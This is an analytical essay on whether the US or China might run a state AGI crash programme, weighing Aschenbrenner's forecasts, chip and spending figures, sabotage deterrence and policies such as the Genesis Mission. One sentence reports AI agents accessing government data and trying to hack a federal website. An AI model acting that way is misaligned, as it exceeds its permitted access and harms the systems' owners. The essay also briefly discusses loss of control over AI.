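At that point the laboratories' secrets become worth stealing. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, so a spy who copies the file has the finished product. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could hold off China's intelligence services. He thinks finding Chinese spies in the laboratories could help trigger a government project, and that security alone might justify one.

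In his scenario, the state finally takes charge, though perhaps without nationalising anything. The government might work with the laboratories much as the Defense Department works with Boeing, or the laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily in a joint venture. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the chips and power. This would still count as an AGI Manhattan Project if the government directed the work.

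This last step is the weakest. Lockheed Martin builds secret aircraft under government security rules, and the government hasn't had to merge it with its rivals. A government worried about spies could require each laboratory to have background checks, guarded buildings and isolated networks. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that private firms may make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a complete one, whereas an AI developer keeps the finished model on its own computers. He thinks officials won't let a chief executive control the most powerful weapon in the world. That is plausible, but officials might settle for controlling how companies use and release their models.

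### How his dates have held up

| What Aschenbrenner expected | When | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Largely came true |
| AI brings big technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025–26 | About $60 billion in March 2026 |
| Washington asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Some officials were asking by 2024 |
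| AI agents start to automate office jobs widely | 2027–28 | Small effects so far |
| A government project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | No sign of one |

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done much better than his political ones. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Claude 3 Opus scored 60 per cent when Aschenbrenner was writing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has since scored 94 per cent. The revenue figure comes from *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a scorecard with analysis mostly by Anthropic's Claude. His revenue forecast was off by less than a factor of two, which is not a serious error.

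By May 2026, Dubach had marked eight of the technical and infrastructure forecasts as right and eight others as wrong. Those marked wrong included forecasts of a voluntary merger of the laboratories, trillions of dollars from Congress, a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls. It was too early to mark the first three wrong, because Aschenbrenner gave the project until 2028 to begin. He also expected the government to be late, as it was in the early work on the atomic bomb, when the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant.

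The judgment on export controls may also have been premature. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by November the US government and American labs were trying to stop Chinese companies from smuggling Nvidia chips, renting them abroad, and training on the outputs of American models.

A more serious problem for Aschenbrenner is that freely downloadable models have stayed competitive. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) calls this his clearest miss, since he expected them to fall a couple of years behind. If a rival can download a model nearly as good as the best secret one, securing the laboratories protects much less.

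Officials have adopted the language of Aschenbrenner's forecast faster than they have done what it predicted. A congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In September 2026 the news site Nextgov/FCW reported that OpenAI agents had accessed Census and SEC data and tried to hack an Education Department website. These incidents were close to the kind of demonstration that Aschenbrenner thought would frighten officials in Washington into acting.

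But that month the White House chose to rely on the companies. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) described their agreement with President Trump as voluntary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

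Days later, Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Aschenbrenner would expect intelligence officials to gain influence in this way. Still, the administration has so far treated rivalry with China mainly as a reason to let private firms move faster.

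### Where automation could add to the fear

Some officials distrust test scores and company announcements, but visible automation might convince them that AGI is near. That could lead to a state project only if AI transforms many workplaces some years before it can do AI research. Suppose that models could handle most routine office work by 2028, but that training one able to do research took a hundred times more computing power. Governments would see the layoffs, realise what a better model might do, and have time to take over the largest data centres before anyone trained it.

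AI seems more likely to automate AI research before it causes mass layoffs than after. Much AI research is programming, which is one of the first tasks that language models learned to do well. Laboratories can also use a new model on the day they finish it, while a bank may need years to reorganise around it. Mass layoffs would then come too late to serve as a warning.

Officials can also see AI's military importance before it causes layoffs, because their own experts can test whether a model can break into a copy of a military network. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, citing their military uses. This measure, one of the most important in the rivalry, came eight weeks before ChatGPT's release and before language models had displaced a noticeable number of workers.

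Automation could also matter because it makes a country more powerful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI agents as a way of turning capital into labour. A country's strength would then depend on how capable its AI agents were and how many chips it had to run them. Suppose a country has enough chips for AI agents to do the work of 100 million people. A rival that stole the model but had a tenth as many chips would gain the equivalent of only 10 million workers.

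Rivals would have reason to fear the extra production from automation, not the unemployment. In the simple model of bottleneck tasks, a country whose machines do half of all tasks produces twice as much when displaced workers move to other tasks as when they stay idle. A country that automates and keeps its people employed is therefore the more dangerous competitor.

A government that feared a rival's industrial strength could respond by building factories and robots of its own, and might not need better AI to do so. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest that AI systems able to replace human workers directly could give their developer a large economic advantage without further advances in capabilities. The fear of falling behind industrially is therefore at least as good a reason to spread today's AI through the economy as to start a crash programme for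 AGI.

### China's robots, workers and chips

China is a good test because it automates factories on a far larger scale than any other country. In 2025 it installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, and roughly twice as many per worker. If automation pushed governments towards AGI, the effect should be strong in China.

China's ageing workforce makes factory automation easier to accept. The country's population has fallen every year since 2022, and in 2025 the government began to raise the retirement age for the first time since the 1950s. Many robots do work that retiring factory workers leave behind. But many young people can't find work. The official unemployment rate for 16- to 24-year-olds reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, after which the statistics office stopped publishing it for several months and then changed the method to exclude students. AI that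 does office work could make life harder for graduates without filling factory vacancies.

The Chinese government has responded by promoting AI and protecting jobs at the same time. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council called for the use of AI throughout the economy, but also told officials to assess the risk to employment and steer innovation towards uses that create work. In December 2025 the labour authorities in Beijing publicised a case in which arbitrators ruled that an employer couldn't lawfully dismiss a worker just because AI had taken over the job. These policies resemble what American voters want, and don't treat job losses as a reason to build AGI.

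China has ambitions for general AI. A 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to general AI and its risks. But China's published plans are mostly about applying AI in industry and public services. The closest it has come to a crash programme is in chips, where a national investment fund raised a further 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion, in 2024. American export controls made that effort much more urgent.

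China's shortage of chips is severe. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia could support the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, and estimated from these how much power the buildings could use and how many chips that power could run. The estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's.

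Chip sales are a broader measure of the gap between China and the United States than one pair of data centres, and the gap they show is almost as striking. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and each does about 0.76 times as much work as an H100. Together, they would equal about 690,000 H100s, or three-fifths of Colossus 2. This leaves out Huawei's older chips and China's Nvidia chips. Still, a government with so few chips has a much stronger reason to pool them than one whose companies can each afford a giant data centre.

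China's disadvantage is smaller in electricity and buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) said China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap in AI. With plentiful power, a country can use less efficient chips, but it still has to get enough of them.

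Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much as Nvidia. American policy could increase China's computing power quickly, however, by allowing chip sales. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

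An American lead of this size ought to make a crash programme less urgent, but governments may still fear a rival after evidence shows it is far behind. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left it on moral grounds.

### AGI as a kind of electricity

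The critic of Aschenbrenner who called AGI "intelligence on tap" compared it to electricity. Every missile factory needs electricity, but no government ran a Manhattan Project to control it. Armed forces buy steel, computers and power from open industries and keep only the last few steps of production secret, so a foreign engineer can know everything about power stations and still be unable to build a stealth bomber.

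Whether AGI fits this pattern depends on how much work it takes to turn a model into a weapon. In 2024 it took a lot. On a test of real programming problems, GPT-4 could solve only about 2 per cent unaided, and extra software that helped a model plan and check its work raised the figure to at least 14 per cent. Models have since become far better at working alone. If a model can find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software as soon as its developer finishes training it, an army has few final steps to keep secret.

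AI also has a choke point that electricity lacks. Only a few companies can make the best chips or afford the largest data centres, much as only a few countries could enrich uranium in the 1940s. A government could therefore control the most advanced models without taking over every business that uses AI.

Even so, the critic is probably right that a state wouldn't take over the whole industry. If AI agents were doing the work of millions of former employees, moving the models into a secret compound would bring much of the economy to a halt. A government would more likely leave commercial services alone and control only the newest models.

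### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would never let such a project finish. If the United States were about to gain permanent dominance, or to lose control of a dangerous AI, China would have strong reason to interfere. It could begin by spying, then bribe insiders to tamper with training data, hack a data centre's cooling system and, as a last resort, fire missiles. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

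A desert compound full of AI chips would be easy to see from space, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Moving the computers underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

The work on Huawei's site partly supports them. If two researchers can find and measure a data centre using commercial satellite images, an intelligence agency certainly can too. But the top of the researchers' estimated range is almost four times the bottom, and the images don't show what the chips inside are computing. A state might miss the moment to strike, or attack a data centre that was only being used to answer customers' questions. Barnett and Scher add that the standoff requires security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments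 to spy on the project and disrupt it.

States have often decided against using force to stop a rival's nuclear programme, or used it and found that it backfired. The United States considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by greatly expanding its secret work on nuclear weapons.

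A private project with the same goal would be equally vulnerable to attack. No company can threaten to retaliate against China, so a laboratory that feared sabotage would want the government's protection. The risk of sabotage might deter an open bid for dominance but still draw the state further into AI development.

### A project that would probably fail

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of dangerous AI. They think that an American national project would be very dangerous and unlikely to achieve its aims, but that the government will probably try one anyway.

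They list seven ways it could fail. China might overtake it, terrorists might get hold of dangerous AI, or the race might lead to war. Progress might stall for technical reasons. Developers might build a system they couldn't control. Even a controllable superintelligence might not overcome other countries' nuclear weapons, and the people in charge might use it to seize power at home.

As an illustration, if the project had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each of the seven failures and the chances were independent, it would have about a 21 per cent chance (0.8⁷) of avoiding them all. The chances aren't really independent, since a project that stalled for technical reasons would be less likely to start a war.

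Governments will start a project despite poor odds if they think the prize is large enough. When the Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942, nobody knew whether a bomb would work. Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of losing control of AI as high whether the government runs a national project or leaves development to companies. They think a national project carries a greater risk of war but a smaller risk of misuse by terrorists.

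An official who accepted all of this should support the international halt that Barnett and Scher recommend. But an official who thought a halt was impossible could choose the national project based on the same comparison, because it would at least put AI development in fewer hands. Barnett and Scher think that might make development easier to stop later.

### Doubts about the nuclear comparison

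In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), an Arabic translation of a newspaper column, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that the comparison gets the economics wrong. The Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of search engines and online advertising, and private companies financed it first from their own cash and then increasingly through Wall Street. The leading figures in AI are businesspeople with huge conflicts of interest, so when they warn of catastrophe, people suspect them of seeking rules that would protect their own position.

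Tooze is right that AI came from private companies, but governments sometimes take control of privately developed technology. Private companies also developed radio, and the Navy took over the country's commercial radio stations when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. It kept many of them until 1920. War prompted the takeover, much as Aschenbrenner would expect.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model with enormous consequences. But nobody releases nuclear weapons to the public, while much of the harm from AI would come from people misusing a model after its release. Her point suggests that controlling the release of models would often do more for security than racing to build the next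 one.

Officials who compare AGI to the atomic bomb will be more inclined to try to build it first and keep it secret, even if the comparison is misleading.

### Whether danger would deter a government

Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this example and fear that leaders in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 per cent, because losing to a rival could seem worse.

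A simple calculation shows when danger would hold a government back. Using invented values, score winning the race as 1, a world dominated by a rival as 0, a world in which nobody builds AGI as 0.7, and a catastrophe as −5. Let *c* be the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, whoever builds it, and *r* the chance that the rival builds it if the government holds back. If the government races, somebody is certain to build AGI, and the government has an 80 per cent chance of being first. Racing is then worth 0.8(1 − *c*) − 5*c*, and holding back is worth 0.7(1 − *r*) − 5*cr*. Racing is better when

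*r* > 1 − 0.8(1 − *c*)/(0.7 + 5*c*).

| Chance of catastrophe | The government races if it thinks the rival's chance of going ahead is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 40% | 82% |

Greater danger makes restraint more attractive, but a government that is sure its rival will go ahead still does better by racing unless catastrophe is certain. This calculation assumes that racing doesn't make catastrophe more likely. If haste leads to mistakes, the case for restraint is stronger.

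The hydrogen bomb is the closest precedent. Tooze notes that this weapon, rather than the first atomic bombs, brought the danger of destroying civilisation. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised President Harry Truman not to develop it, and most warned that it could become a weapon of genocide. Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he ordered the work to continue. Unemployment had reached nearly 8 per cent that October, but it played no part in his decision.

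Governments sometimes give up terrible weapons. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but the United States already had nuclear weapons, and he saw little military use for germs. Few officials would say that superintelligence has little military use.

The Trump administration's public position also suggests that danger would encourage a government to press ahead. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the administration can dismiss any slowdown as strategically dangerous because it treats American leadership in AI as a matter of national security. The same reasoning would support a state project if officials believed that private firms were too slow or too easy to steal from.

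Job losses would change this calculation only slightly. Voters angry about lost work would make a world without AGI more attractive to a president. With a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, raising that world's value from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the threshold for *r*, above which the government races, from 62 to 66 per cent. Good evidence that China had stopped could matter far more, because it could bring *r* below the threshold even if the president cared nothing for the unemployed. Without such evidence, officials who accepted the danger would probably still try to build AGI first.

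## What a state project could add to private spending

Fear of a rival might persuade a government to start a crash programme for AGI, but the programme would speed up development only if it supplied something companies lacked. In 2020 it could have supplied money, because nobody was spending much on AGI. By 2026 a handful of American companies were investing several times as much, as a share of the economy, as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, so state money would add little unless private investment collapsed. A state could still bring the companies' chips and researchers together, which might save about a year.

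### When money can speed up research

A crash programme spends more money to get results sooner, but this works only for some problems. Levin and Maas say that a problem has a large "surface area" if researchers can divide it into parts and work on them all at once. In 1932 the US government could have spent 40 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because physicists didn't yet know what to work on. Ten years later they had a list of engineering problems, such as enriching uranium, and could give each one to a separate team.

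A formula that engineers use for parallel computing shows how much this matters. Suppose the remaining research would take *T* years at the current pace, and teams can divide a share *p* of it between them, while the rest has to happen in sequence. With *k* times the resources, it takes

*T*(1 − *p* + *p*/*k*) years.

| Share of the work that teams can divide | Ten years of work, with ten times the resources | With unlimited resources |
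|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1 year |

Levin and Maas's "runway" begins when the divisible share is large enough for massive spending to complete the work within a few years. A government that spends heavily before then mostly wastes its money. The US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something like AGI. Levin and Maas think DARPA wrongly believed the field was ready.

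They considered three possibilities for AGI. In 2020 they thought it most likely that the runway lay ahead, and that researchers needed to do more basic science before large sums could help. The field might already have reached the runway, if making models like GPT-3 much bigger was enough to produce AGI. Or there might never be a runway, because research would continue at its ordinary pace until one theoretical breakthrough suddenly turned existing machines into AGI. A crash programme would then have had nothing useful to buy. They thought this unlikely because the closest precedents, from the atomic bomb to the Large Hadron Collider, had all needed engineering on a huge scale.

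A Manhattan Project for AGI can be roughly defined as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. Levin and Maas thought a project of that size would be beyond the private sector and all but a few of the richest states.

To tell whether research had reached the runway, they suggested asking whether researchers could predict how performance rises with money and computing power, how quickly experiments give results, and whether there are several ways round each obstacle. They also noted that in 2020 no AI laboratory had secured a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. If a laboratory could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach, one of those companies would presumably have funded the work.

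### The Manhattan Project's share of today's economy

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4 per cent of US GDP at their peak, which Levin and Maas converted to about $80 billion a year in 2020. Fortune's *U.S. debt now equals the whole economy* (2026) puts the economy at $32 trillion, so the same share is now about $128 billion a year.

Berg and Ho (2025) use a higher benchmark in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for Epoch AI. Their figure for the Apollo years is 0.8 per cent because they count all of NASA's spending.

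| Spending | Amount | Share of a year's US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share, applied to 2026 | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA's peak share, applied to 2026 | $256 billion | 0.8% |
| Nvidia's revenue, latest quarter | $115.8 billion | 0.4% |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, third quarter of 2026 | $210 billion | 0.7% |
| The same four companies, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |

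The capital spending figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up what the four companies report and forecast. At their third-quarter rate, the companies spend the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak year every eight weeks. Their 2026 spending will be nearly three times its 2024 level, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* found that the AI boom vastly exceeds the Manhattan and Apollo projects as a share of the economy.

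Adjusting only for inflation makes the gap look even bigger. TechRadar, citing Reuters, puts the cost of the whole Manhattan Project at about $36 billion in today's money, which the four companies now spend in about sixteen days. Share of GDP is the fairer comparison, because the American economy was much smaller in the 1940s.

Some of the companies' spending has nothing to do with AI. Only $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter went to its cloud division, and much of the rest went to things like warehouses. The companies also spend abroad, so dividing their totals by American GDP overstates the share somewhat. Wachter and Wachter (2026) make the same caveat in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. They add the software company Oracle and reach a total of $755 billion for 2026. The same five companies invested $155 billion in 2022, before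 the boom. Even if all of that was for things other than AI, and the companies still spend as much on those things, about $600 billion of the 2026 total is left for AI. As a share of GDP, that is almost five times as much as the Manhattan Project.

Nvidia's revenue shouldn't be added to these totals, since much of it is the same money, which the big companies pay for chips.

### Why a state would struggle to outspend the companies

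Levin and Maas took the absence of multibillion-dollar laboratories as evidence that the runway hadn't begun. Such laboratories now exist, so by that test it has. Companies also have formulas for predicting how much a model will improve with more computing power, which is another sign Levin and Maas suggested.

However, the spending is weaker evidence about AGI than it looks, because a company can justify a data centre by the customers who will rent it, whatever it believes about AGI. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of superintelligence, found none in Amazon's or Google's latest remarks to investors. The companies could also be wrong about demand. Wachter and Wachter say the companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment.

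Levin and Maas expected that a government would have to pay for the last stage of AGI research because nobody else could. They used two yardsticks for such a programme, the Manhattan Project's share of GDP and a size 10 to 100 times that of existing projects. In 2020 a budget of $80 billion a year met both. It was 80 times the $1 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI the year before, which Microsoft was spreading over several years. A programme with the same share of GDP would now be about a sixth the size of the four companies' investment, so it would no longer meet the second yardstick.

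Meta expects to invest about $140 billion in 2026, so a state project would need ten times as much, or $1.4 trillion, to meet that criterion against Meta alone. According to *National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026), the Trump administration had asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for all of defence in 2027, and officials were already preparing for closer to $1.1 trillion. Ten times what all four companies invest would be $7.3 trillion, roughly the entire federal budget. Countries have devoted that much of their economy to a single purpose only in total war.

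A smaller programme that added $128 billion a year to the companies' $730 billion would increase resources by a factor of about 1.18. If 90 per cent of the work can be divided, the formula above gives 8.7 years instead of ten. If companies were only three years from AGI, the extra money would save about five months.

### What a state could gain by pooling chips

A government could probably add more by combining what companies already have. The companies train rival models on separate chips and hide their discoveries from one another, so they repeat many of the same experiments. A single project could use all the chips for one training run and let researchers from different companies share their findings.

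In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ computing operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and 500 times as many as the largest run had used at the time of the estimate. They assumed that the government would consolidate private computing power, spend as large a share of GDP on the project as NASA spent at its peak, and have plenty of political support.

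They made the calculation in two ways. First, they worked out what $244 billion a year would buy over three years, assuming that a fifth went on costs other than hardware and that each dollar bought 30 per cent more computing power each year. If the chips ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of their full speed, they would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Second, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

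Private companies' spending has since overtaken the budget in the first calculation, which was $732 billion over three years. Wachter and Wachter's totals for 2025 to 2027 add up to $2.2 trillion. About half of that is an estimate for 2027, for which no company has yet given a formal figure. Companies have therefore already bought or ordered most of what Berg and Ho imagined the government paying for, so a state project starting now would mainly need to bring it together in one place.

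Consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, which Berg and Ho think would bring progress forward by about a year. This is consistent with the growth in computing power for the largest training runs, which is about fourfold a year. The gain looks slightly smaller based on current spending. Amazon accounts for $220 billion of the four companies' $730 billion, so their combined budget is about 3.3 times Amazon's, equivalent to ten months of growth at that rate. This estimate is very rough because Amazon rents much of its computing power to AI developers.

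A training run that happens a year early doesn't necessarily produce AGI a year early. Before a very large run, developers have to test their methods at smaller scales, often one test after another. Berg and Ho suggest that this was partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected. A run on every available chip would also leave none for customers. For 100 days, companies would lose their revenue from AI services, and the hospitals, banks and software firms that use those services would have to work without them.

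### Electricity, priority and secrecy

A government might help with land and electricity, which companies can't always get by paying more. Berg and Ho calculate that the training run they consider would need 7.4 gigawatts at a single site, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts normally take around five years to build, while xAI built its Colossus data centre in just over four months.

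Berg and Ho still didn't expect electricity to be the main obstacle. Developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put a project's orders first. It could also take power from existing plants. Expanding the planned data centre at Abilene in Texas to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2 per cent of the state's generating capacity, and doing the same at Homer City in Pennsylvania would take about 6 per cent. Berg and Ho thought local people would barely feel it, which looks optimistic after November's votes against data centres.

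The original Manhattan Project had a top priority rating that let it take scarce materials ahead of other wartime users. This kind of priority moves one buyer to the front of the queue for chips or turbines but doesn't increase the supply, so everybody else waits longer.

A state could also keep secrets better than a company, by vetting staff and prosecuting leaks. But secrecy mainly slows rivals, and it can also slow the project itself. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what their own job required, but Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos because he thought it would help them solve problems faster.

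A government could supply most of these things to private laboratories without directing their research, for example by speeding up permits and reserving electricity. Pooling the companies' chips for one training run is harder to do without such direction, because someone has to decide which run gets them.

### What a state project could lose

The first loss might be researchers. In 2025 Meta offered a few AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, while most federal civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000. A contractor could pay more than the civil service, but probably not nearly as much as Meta. Some researchers would refuse to work on a secret military project at any salary, and many foreign nationals would struggle to get security clearance. Levin and Maas point out that hiring twice as many researchers doesn't produce twice as many discoveries. The same reasoning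 suggests that losing a few exceptional people could hurt a project far out of proportion to their number.

Government buying is also slow. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. An AI chip would become obsolete in far less time. Governments can buy much faster in an emergency. In 2020 the US government ordered covid vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and the first Americans outside trials received them that December. But it did this by backing several competing companies rather than merging them.

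Competition has been very useful in AI. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT series while Google was slower to see what it could do. If everyone had worked for a single project, its director might have made the same mistake, and no rival would have exposed it. The Manhattan Project guarded against this kind of risk by trying several ways of enriching uranium at once and making plutonium as well. An AGI project could do the same, but each extra approach would use some of the computing power that the government had worked to combine.

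Levin and Maas add that a government rushing to AGI might change its immigration, intellectual property and export rules in ways that disrupt research elsewhere. Companies and universities outside the project would then progress more slowly, and the project would have fewer of their ideas to use.

These drawbacks are hard to quantify, but pooling would save only about a year. If merging the laboratories, moving the staff and agreeing on who was in charge took a year, the country would be no closer to AGI than if the government had done nothing.

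### When public money would matter more

A state project would add more in a country without giant AI companies. Britain's economy is worth about $4 trillion, and 0.4 per cent of that is $16 billion a year. That would transform British AI research, though the four American companies together invested as much every week in the third quarter. Pooling resources would also do more for China, because it is short of chips.

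If a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, cut off the supply of new ones, American companies would have to work with the chips they already had. Berg and Ho note that Nvidia might then be unable to supply a national project, but that the government would have more reason to push for one. Combining existing chips would be one of the few ways left to train a bigger model.

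The last step to AGI might also need a training run that no company could easily pay for alone. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could together invest $1 trillion in 2027. If a single run cost that much, the state would be the obvious partner.

The most important condition is a fall in private investment. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70 per cent from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. The companies can borrow or sell shares to cover the gap, but only while investors expect the spending to pay off.

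If investors lost patience and the big companies cut their investment to $150 billion a year, about what they spent in 2022 and 2023, a government programme of $128 billion would almost double the total. Today it would add less than a fifth. The state might also be able to buy unfinished data centres cheaply from struggling companies. It would need to do so quickly, because about 65 per cent of Google's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to last only six years.

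The federal government could afford $128 billion a year, but replacing all the lost investment would be much harder. The four companies' $730 billion is about two-thirds of a $1.1 trillion defence budget. *Three Big Numbers* (Bernstein, 2026) put the federal debt at $31.3 trillion in May, already about as large as the economy.

If investment collapsed, job losses would be less likely to cause the project. Investors would be most likely to abandon AI if it had disappointed them, and AI that disappointed them probably wouldn't be replacing many workers. Politicians would also find it hard to win support for a huge AGI programme just after the private one had failed.

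A recession could leave the government facing mass layoffs and an AI industry short of cash at the same time. Firms might cut jobs that AI could do, as Goldman Sachs expects them to in a downturn, while lenders stopped funding new data centres for reasons unrelated to how well AI worked. Government money would then make far more difference than it does now, but the government could still lend that money to the companies.

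## What governments have started, proposed and could do by law

An official commission asked the US Congress for an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024, and a year later President Trump launched a scientific programme that he compared to the original Manhattan Project. Both cited competition with other countries, and neither cited job losses as a reason. The US government also has legal powers it could use to take control of private AI development, and in 2026 it threatened to use the most important of them against a frontier AI laboratory.

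### The commission that wanted a race to AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress. In November 2024 it made 32 recommendations, and the top one was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The commission defined AGI as a system that would at least match people in every cognitive domain and beat the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

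The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. A company is more likely to build a huge data centre for the government if it knows that payments won't stop after a year. The commission also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority for military orders. A chipmaker that receives a DX order has to fill it before any lower-rated or commercial order.

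Private companies would therefore do much of the work, as DuPont did at Hanford. The commission didn't say how much the programme should cost or how closely the government should direct the research. Long contracts and fast deliveries could support several competing laboratories as easily as a single state project.

The commission's reason was rivalry between countries. Commission member Jacob Helberg argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Two other members were still making the case in a February 2025 interview with Axios (2025), which reported a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China.

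Congress did much less than supporters of a government programme to build AGI wanted. In its annual defence act of December 2025, it required the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, but didn't create such a programme.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. In his order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he said America was in a race for global dominance in AI and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy, which grew out of that project and oversees 17 national laboratories, leads the work. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years.

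The main part is a computing platform for scientists. The department plans to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories, and add AI models to help researchers plan experiments, run them and interpret the results. Trump gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) gives examples of what the platform is for. One challenge is to make decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster. Others are to digitise eight decades of nuclear research, to design materials in months instead of decades, and to make particle accelerators run themselves.

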